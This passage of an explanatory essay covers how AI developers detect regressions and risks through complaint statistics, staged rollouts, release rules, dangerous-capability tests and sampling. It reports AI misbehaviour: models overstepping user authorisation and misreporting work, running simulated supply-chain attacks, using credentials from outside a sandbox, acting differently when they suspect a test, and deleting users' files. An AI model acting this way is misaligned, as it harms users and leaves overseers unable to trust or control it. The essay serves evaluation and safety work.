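Now suppose a bug affects only 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing bug did at first, and people complain about 10% of the affected requests. The overall complaint rate rises from 0.5% to only 0.576% (0.992 × 0.5% + 0.008 × 10%), and the formula gives about 145,000 conversations per group. Because complaints come in whole numbers, a standard correction raises this figure to about 148,000 and the figure for the first case to about 24,000. In the first case, the developer would be trying to distinguish about 120 complaints from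 168.

If the same bug affects 16% of requests, the complaint rate rises to about 2%, and roughly 1,000 conversations per group are enough to detect the bug. These complaint rates are invented, but they show how a fault that was almost invisible in early August could become obvious by the end of the month.

The formula assumes that each conversation is independent. One angry user who complains ten times breaks that assumption, so real products need larger groups. The formula also assumes that the groups differ only in the version they use. This week's complaints aren't directly comparable with last week's, because a popular post about Claude getting worse may lead more people to complain even if the model hasn't changed. The developer also has to choose the sample size in advance. If it checks at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm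 rises from 5% to about 19%.

Complaint counts also miss problems in work that nobody is watching. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who points out that people working directly with an agent notice and correct a drop in quality, but in an automated pipeline the drop may not show until several tasks later.

### Linking complaints to changes

The developer can detect a fault much sooner if it knows which conversations to compare. In the routing example, users complain about 10% of the requests that go to the wrong servers and 0.5% of the rest. Comparing the two kinds of server takes only about 100 conversations from each, instead of 148,000. The developer can make this comparison only if it records which server handled each conversation.

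OpenAI built such a system in October 2025, when users said that its coding agent, Codex, had got worse. The company's own usage and product data showed no obvious problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team upgraded the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware involved. The team was soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. All OpenAI staff switched to the same setup as outside users, and the team removed over 60 optional settings to leave fewer possible causes.

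The engineers also looked for patterns in which users stopped coming back, by hardware, software version, time of day and several other factors. Searching so many combinations can easily produce false leads, but the team also tested each type of hardware directly. Some older machines did slightly worse, which fitted the pattern in user behaviour, and OpenAI removed them.

Developers should keep a dated list of every change, including routine ones, and consult it whenever complaints rise. In August 2025 this might have led Anthropic to the traffic change within a day. Sometimes several changes cause a problem in combination, so engineers have to test them together as well as separately. OpenAI suspected that this had happened with GPT-4o's training changes, and Anthropic found that the word limit hurt coding when combined with other edits to the instructions.

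### Staged rollouts and waiting periods

In a staged rollout the developer gives a change to a small share of users first, which limits the harm and leaves everyone else as a comparison group. But a small group takes a long time to reveal a small problem. The table assumes a product with 1,000,000 conversations a month and uses the same complaint rates as before. (If the old version has r times as many conversations as the new one, p₁(1 − p₁) in the formula is divided by r.)

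| Share of conversations on the new version | Days to detect a rise from 0.5% to 0.7% | Days to detect the bug that affects 0.8% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 | 236 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 26 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 9 |

A developer that stays at 1% for two days and sees no rise in complaints has learned little except that nothing terrible happened to most users. Moving to 10% for a week would probably reveal the general decline but not the narrower bug. A company with 100 times as many conversations could get the same information 100 times faster, so the largest developers can start with very small groups.

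Complaints during a rollout are even less useful for finding failures that users rarely notice, such as the invented assistant's wrong drug doses. During 4.4 days at 10%, the new version would give about seven wrong doses, and probably nobody would report any of them. A pharmacist or a good grader therefore has to check the conversations from the rollout.

Some faults also take time to appear, however many people have the new version. A million conversations in the first 30 minutes couldn't have revealed Claude Code's clearing bug, because no session would have been idle for an hour. Users may enjoy flattery on the first day but tire of it by the end of the week. The waiting period should therefore depend on which failures the developer is worried about.

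The first group should be a random sample if the developer wants to compare complaint rates. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to enterprise customers who used its Daybreak cybersecurity platform, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. This was a sensible precaution against hacking, but security specialists' complaints are a poor predictor of everyone else's. The staged release also drew complaints about the wait from subscribers who were used to getting new models on launch day, and Altman apologised.

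### When complaints are unfounded

Developers have some reason to be sceptical of complaints that a model has got worse. Users can be disappointed without any fault in the model, for example because early successes led them to try harder tasks. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, called Anthropic's August 2025 problems notable because such complaints so often turn out to be unfounded. In this case, Anthropic confirmed that Opus 4.1 had been worse for 56.5 hours.

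The Codex investigation found some support for both sides. The engineers found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline, but they did find several small ones. One was a bug that could make the agent switch languages mid-sentence, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. People had also changed how they used Codex. More sessions ran long enough for the agent to replace its history with a summary, which made it less accurate, and users were connecting more outside tools.

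However, the investigation also missed a fault, which Fitch describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. OpenAI had shipped it on October 1, 2025, and it was still there after the investigation ended. The fault changed the environment in which Codex ran other programs. It produced no obvious error message and appeared only in public versions of the software on computers with certain settings. Fitch, a Codex user, reported it in January 2026 with the cause and a way to reproduce it, and a fix followed. This is one user's account and doesn't show how many people had the problem, but it is a good reason not to treat the failure to find a large fault as proof that every complaint was wrong.

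Users' measurements can conflict too. Nolan reports that the head of the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Nolan also cites results from another firm, Veracode, as a sign of decline, but they show little change. Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. The two firms measured different things, and a developer would need to know how each firm got its result before acting on it.

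A developer needs a standard for when to act that depends on how bad the alleged failure is. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated after a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that this mostly happened when people gave Codex full access to their computer without the usual protections, and the model mistakenly deleted the user's home folder while trying to set up a temporary one. A developer shouldn't wait for 24,000 conversations before investigating a failure that serious. A handful of posts that a model "feels dumber" would justify a look at recent changes, but not much more.

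The standard should also depend on how costly it is to act. If undoing a change costs C, leaving a real fault in place costs L, and the chance that the fault is real is p, undoing the change is worthwhile when

p × L > C

Suppose one in ten surges of complaints reflects a real fault, and leaving a fault in place does 30 times as much harm as removing a new line from the instructions. The developer should remove the line, because any chance of a fault above 1 in 30 justifies it. Withdrawing a whole model that many people find useful might do 20 times as much harm as removing the line. The developer would then need to be at least 67% sure of a fault, and should investigate first. These figures are guesses, but writing them down makes it harder to dismiss every complaint as noise or to panic over each one.

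### Rules to set before the results arrive

Before a release there are no public complaints yet, and the conflict is usually between different kinds of internal evidence. People who have worked on a model for months will be tempted to trust whichever result favours a launch. They can guard against this by agreeing beforehand what they will do:

| Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|
| The model fails a blocking test but does well on everything else | Don't release it |
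| The result of a blocking test is unclear | Collect more cases |
| Scores and the user trial look good, but expert testers object | Pause, and test the objection |
| Users prefer the new version, but it does worse on honesty or safety | Don't count the preference in its favour |

The second row is easy to overlook. Suppose the makers of the invented assistant decide to block any version that flatters users about bad plans in more than 5% of conversations. They check 500 of the new version's replies and find a rate of 4.2%, with a 95% interval of 2.4% to 6.0%, so the version may well be over the limit. With 10,000 replies at the same rate, the interval would be 3.8% to 4.6%, and the version would pass. They can get that many replies before launch by replaying past conversations. A rule that blocks a release only when a test finds a significant decline gives makers an incentive to run small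 tests, which rarely find one.

Expert testers' impressions are harder to build into a release rule. Lambert notes that odd-feeling models are common, and that testers can convince themselves a model is good or bad. If they find something slightly wrong with every version, giving them a veto would stop all releases. But they can often turn a feeling into a test within a day. OpenAI's testers could have collected 100 pairs of replies, each with one from the old GPT-4o and one from the new, and asked colleagues who didn't know which was which to pick the more flattering reply in each pair. If the two versions were equally flattering, the colleagues would pick the new version's reply in 65 or more pairs less than once in 500 such tests.

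A sensible rule would let testers delay a release despite good scores, but not approve one that has failed a blocking test. A mistaken objection would then delay the release by a few days. If the follow-up test is inconclusive and the testers still object, a person the company named in advance should decide. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* specifies who decides when a model has the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, top management can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

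In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. The model was less likely than earlier ones to give up on a task, but it didn't meet the company's bar for staying within what users had authorised or for reporting its work accurately, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe, and that OpenAI had been aiming for an October launch. OpenAI had promised this kind of block after GPT-4o. Neither report gives the threshold the model missed, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI set it before seeing the results.

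## Risks that each approach misses

OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because its tests had revealed the problem. A release rule doesn't help with a failure that no test reveals. Benchmark suites and user reports both tend to miss some harms, and finding these takes other methods, such as expert adversarial testing, in which specialists try to make a model behave harmfully.

### Harms too severe to wait for

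If a model ignores the format users ask for, its developer can fix the problem after they complain. But if a model helps somebody make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, the first report may come after people have died. Ordinary benchmark suites don't help much either, because a high score in chemistry or coding doesn't establish whether a model could carry out an attack from start to finish. Developers and government institutes therefore run dangerous-capability tests, often with the model's safeguards switched off to learn what an attacker who bypassed them could do.

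According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building one such test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. The network has no deliberately planted weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* puts the counts at 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI confirmed in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but the results became public only two weeks after the launch.

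A model that succeeds 78% of the time would succeed in 12 runs out of 12 about one time in twenty, so this result doesn't mean that the model always succeeds. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, so the test provides little evidence about breaking in from outside. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, warns that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. Haigh adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The test still achieved its main purpose of detecting a large increase in hacking ability without waiting for a real attack.

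Biological weapons are harder to test for, because evaluators can't let a model help build a real one. Instead, they give people a safer task that needs similar skills. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's results from an exercise with bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Of 16 participants, 13 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

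Anthropic already assumes that several of its models can help people with basic technical training make known weapons. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed the tests of Mythos 5.1, the company's assessment therefore focuses on whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached this second threshold. It had decided the same about Mythos 5, but called that "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Zvi agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but asks what result would have changed it. This is a fair criticism, because if nobody sets a number in advance, each new model can be slightly more dangerous than the last without any of them reaching the threshold.

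Outside testers also need the developer's permission. Anthropic didn't give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, although it gave access to similar American organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose a model handles n independent test prompts without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

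p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% after 1,000 prompts without a failure, or 3 in a million after 1,000,000. At 3 in a million, a service with a billion monthly conversations would have 3,000 failures a month.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit on replaying past conversations, giving the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million conversations has only about a 9.5% chance of containing such a failure (1 − 0.9999999^1,000,000), although the large service would have about 100 of them a month. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, the developer would need to replay about 30 million conversations, and the grader would then have to detect it.

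They suggest stratified sampling as a future improvement. The evaluator divides conversations into groups, samples a larger share from the groups where failures are likely, and then corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling. Suppose 450 of the invented assistant's 500 monthly wrong doses occur in the 10,000 conversations that name a drug, and the other 50 occur in the remaining conversations. The team reviews 2,000 conversations from each group.

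| Group | Conversations per month | Reviewed | Wrong doses found | Estimate per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a drug | 10,000 | 2,000 | 90 | 450 |
| Everything else | 990,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

Without the correction, the team would calculate a failure rate of 90 in 4,000, which implies 22,500 wrong doses a month. With the correction, each reviewed conversation counts as the number of conversations it represents, 5 in the first group and 495 in the second. The estimate is then 450 wrong doses a month, with a 95% interval of about 360 to 540 for the first group. An even sample of 4,000 conversations would have contained about two wrong doses, far too few for a useful estimate.

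Despite the zero in the second row, the true rate in that group could be as high as 0.15% by the 3/n rule, or nearly 1,500 wrong doses a month. To lower that limit to 100 a month, the team would have to review about 30,000 of these conversations and find no wrong doses. Stratified sampling therefore works best when the evaluators already have a good idea of where the failures are.

Specialists can construct extreme situations and see what the model does. If they provoke a catastrophic failure, the developer learns that it is possible and can work on preventing it, but doesn't learn how often it would happen in real use.

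### Misuse that satisfies the user

User reports can miss misuse because a fraudster who wanted a convincing phishing email and got one is more likely to give a thumbs-up than to report it. Benchmarks of harmful requests cover some misuse, but they tend to contain obvious requests, so they can miss someone who asks for a polite payment reminder and then changes the bank details.

Searching for unhappy users, as Sheahan did at OpenAI, mostly finds misuse that went badly for the user. In one conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly guaranteed that its prompts would get past another service's content filters. The prompts didn't work, the user became frustrated, and the AI judges noticed. If they had worked, the user would have been pleased and the search would probably have missed the conversation. (OpenAI didn't consider what this user was trying to do a violation of its usage rules, but the same would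 be true of a fraud.)

Developers can instead have a model screen conversations for signs of misuse, whatever the user's mood. Suppose 100 of a million conversations involve fraud, and a monitor catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the rest. It will produce 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. A second, more careful check may not settle the doubtful cases, because the conversation may lack the necessary context. For example, a request to rewrite a plea for money could come from a scammer or from someone who needs help.

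Before release, adversarial testers can look for ways to get harmful help from the model. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) stress that the success of such attacks depends on how many attempts the tester makes, and they want evaluators to fix that number in advance. For example, if an attack works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). A test that made only one attempt per request could easily make the model seem safe.

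### Harm to people outside the conversation

Some users harm other people without meaning to. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to write a negative review of a plumber who arrived late. The assistant adds that the plumber overcharges pensioners, which the user never said. The user likes the forceful style, posts the review without checking it and gives the assistant a thumbs-up. The plumber loses customers and may never find out that an AI wrote the accusation.

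A benchmark would catch a model's invented accusation against a third party only if it was designed to check for such claims. Many graders assess whether the reply was accurate and helpful to the user, and a grader that can't check the facts may accept the accusation as something the user believes. The simplest remedy is to add a separate question about whether the reply could harm anyone other than the user.

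People outside the conversation can also help write the tests. A landlord would probably think of different failures than a tenant would, and a teacher would probably think of different ones than a student who wants an essay. Developers should also accept complaints from people who don't have an account, since they can't use a button inside the app.

### Slow harms

An assistant can harm someone through many conversations that each look acceptable. A lonely user might talk to it for ten minutes one evening and feel better. If the same user talks to it for two hours every evening and stops seeing friends, something has gone wrong, but a reviewer may find no single reply to mark as a failure.

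The emotional-dependence grader that Williams and colleagues used could catch a model that tells users it understands them better than their friends do. But the grader can't measure whether users become more dependent, because each replay covers only one reply. Complaints don't measure this either, because by the time users recognise the problem, they may have to describe months of use, which is hard to fit into a report about one answer.

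A developer could review a volunteer's conversations over several months and look for longer sessions or fewer mentions of other people. But loneliness may be why someone uses the assistant so much, and the developer couldn't separate that from the assistant's own effect. A better test would be to randomly assign volunteers to the old or new version and ask them about their lives at intervals. Suppose 10% of people who use the old version say after three months that they see their friends less. The developer would need about 1,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 13% with the new version, by the same formula as for complaint rates.

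OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a three-month study of GPT-6 Astra begun at its release would have ended after its successor came out. Developers could still learn which design choices tend to increase dependence, such as whether the assistant starts conversations or remembers personal details, and apply that to later models. But they can't expect to finish such a study of each new model before releasing it.

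### Errors that users can't recognise

Under-reporting is worst when the user can't tell that the answer is wrong. In one conversation Sheahan describes, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its centre was. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake and insisted that there was no evidence of a recent one in the user's area. The user could object because they had felt the earthquake, but someone asking on behalf of a relative in another city might have believed the answer.

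Benchmarks are useful here because an expert can prepare the right answers in advance. But this works only for questions with a known answer, and people increasingly ask for research plans, business strategies and other work that has none. Experts then have to judge each reply. In the biology exercise, Mythos 5.2 produced a plan that would probably have impressed a beginner, but experts found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimating how new a small variation was.

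Even experts may miss an error in a long and polished answer. An evaluator can estimate how often by planting known mistakes. Suppose a colleague plants 40 serious errors in 200 treatment plans written by a model, and the doctor reviewing them finds 28, or 70%. If the doctor also finds 14 of the model's own errors, the model probably made closer to 20 (14 ÷ 0.7), provided that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

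### New features and long autonomous work

Past conversations can't contain uses of a feature that doesn't exist yet. The invented assistant sometimes promises to email a summary, although the app can't send email. This only wastes the user's time now, but if the developer adds email, the assistant could send private medical details to the wrong person, and replaying last month's conversations wouldn't show it doing so. Williams and colleagues warn that stratified sampling doesn't solve this problem, because there may be no old conversations that prompt the model to use its new ability. A developer has to write new scenarios, have staff try the feature with dummy accounts, and begin with a small rollout.

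Long autonomous work gives a model more opportunities to fail. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of handling each step correctly and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is 37%. Agents can sometimes correct their mistakes, but they can also build on them for hours while nobody is watching. Most benchmark tasks are too short to reveal these failures, and users who see only the finished work can't report what the agent did along the way.

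AISI's pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra looked for one such failure, attacks on outsiders. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model created fake identities. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) adds that it pushed malicious code into simulated software projects. AISI had chosen situations that invited an attack and had switched off the filters meant to block it, so the 29.2% figure doesn't predict how often the model would attack during real tasks. But the test found a dangerous habit without exposing real people to it.

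When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misaligned behaviour as low, up from very low, because of real incidents of this kind during cybersecurity tests.

### Models that behave well because they recognise a test

All of these tests become less informative if the model realises it is being tested. In one test reported in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

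Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility that it was in a test in 96% of runs, but this doesn't show that it was convinced or that it behaved differently as a result. The figure comes from one test, so it doesn't establish how often the model is suspicious with ordinary users. AISI had very few runs in which the model gave no sign of suspicion, about 20 if there were 500 in total. If the model behaved well in all 20, its rate of misbehaviour when unsuspecting could still be as high as 14%. The rate could be even higher if those 20 runs were the ones with the least temptation.

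Anthropic's own tests also may not show how a model will behave at work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that the model wasn't supposed to leave. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This is a large improvement if the model would behave the same way at work. But Mythos 5.2 also suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The company therefore also relies on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, external testing and research into the model's internal workings.

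Williams and colleagues compared alignment tests with replayed conversations, and an AI grader more often judged that awareness of being tested had affected the model's decisions in the alignment tests. For capability tests, Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's concern that a model might hide a dangerous ability, either on its own or because someone told it to. A success in Zero Energy is therefore stronger evidence than a failure would have been.

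Evaluators also learn more from bad behaviour in a test than from good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that the victim of an attack was simulated. They recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. In real use, the model could make the same mistake about a real person.

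More realistic tests should help, and Anthropic now bases some of its scenarios on real internal transcripts. But Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect, so if models said less often that they suspected a test, that wouldn't necessarily mean they recognised fewer tests. Developers also need to compare test results with the model's behaviour after release, particularly in long tasks where it has access to valuable systems.

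### Which method can find which risk

In the table, "before" and "after" mean that a method has a reasonable chance of finding the risk before or after release. Transcript review means reading real conversations with the released model. Replay uses an even sample of past conversations unless the entry mentions stratified sampling.

| Risk | Benchmark suites | User reports | Transcript review | Replay | Expert adversarial testing |
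|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons or major cyberattacks | Before, with dangerous-capability tests | Hardly | After, if monitors flag it | Hardly | Before |
| Very rare failures | Hardly | After, if someone notices | Hardly | Before, with stratified sampling | Before, but not how often they occur |
| Misuse that satisfies the user | Before, for obvious requests | Hardly | After | Before, for common misuse | Before |
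| Harm to people outside the conversation | Hardly | Hardly | After | Before, if the grader checks for it | Before |
| Slow harms | Hardly | Hardly | After, across many conversations | Hardly | Hardly |
| Errors users can't recognise | Before, with an answer key | Hardly | After, with expert readers | Before, with a good grader | Before |
| Failures of new features | Hardly | After | After | Hardly | Before |
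| Failures in long autonomous work | Before, for the few long tasks | After, if the result looks wrong | After | Before, if the tools are realistic | Before |
| Good behaviour only when a model suspects a test | Hardly | After, if someone notices | After | Before, if the model isn't suspicious | Hardly |
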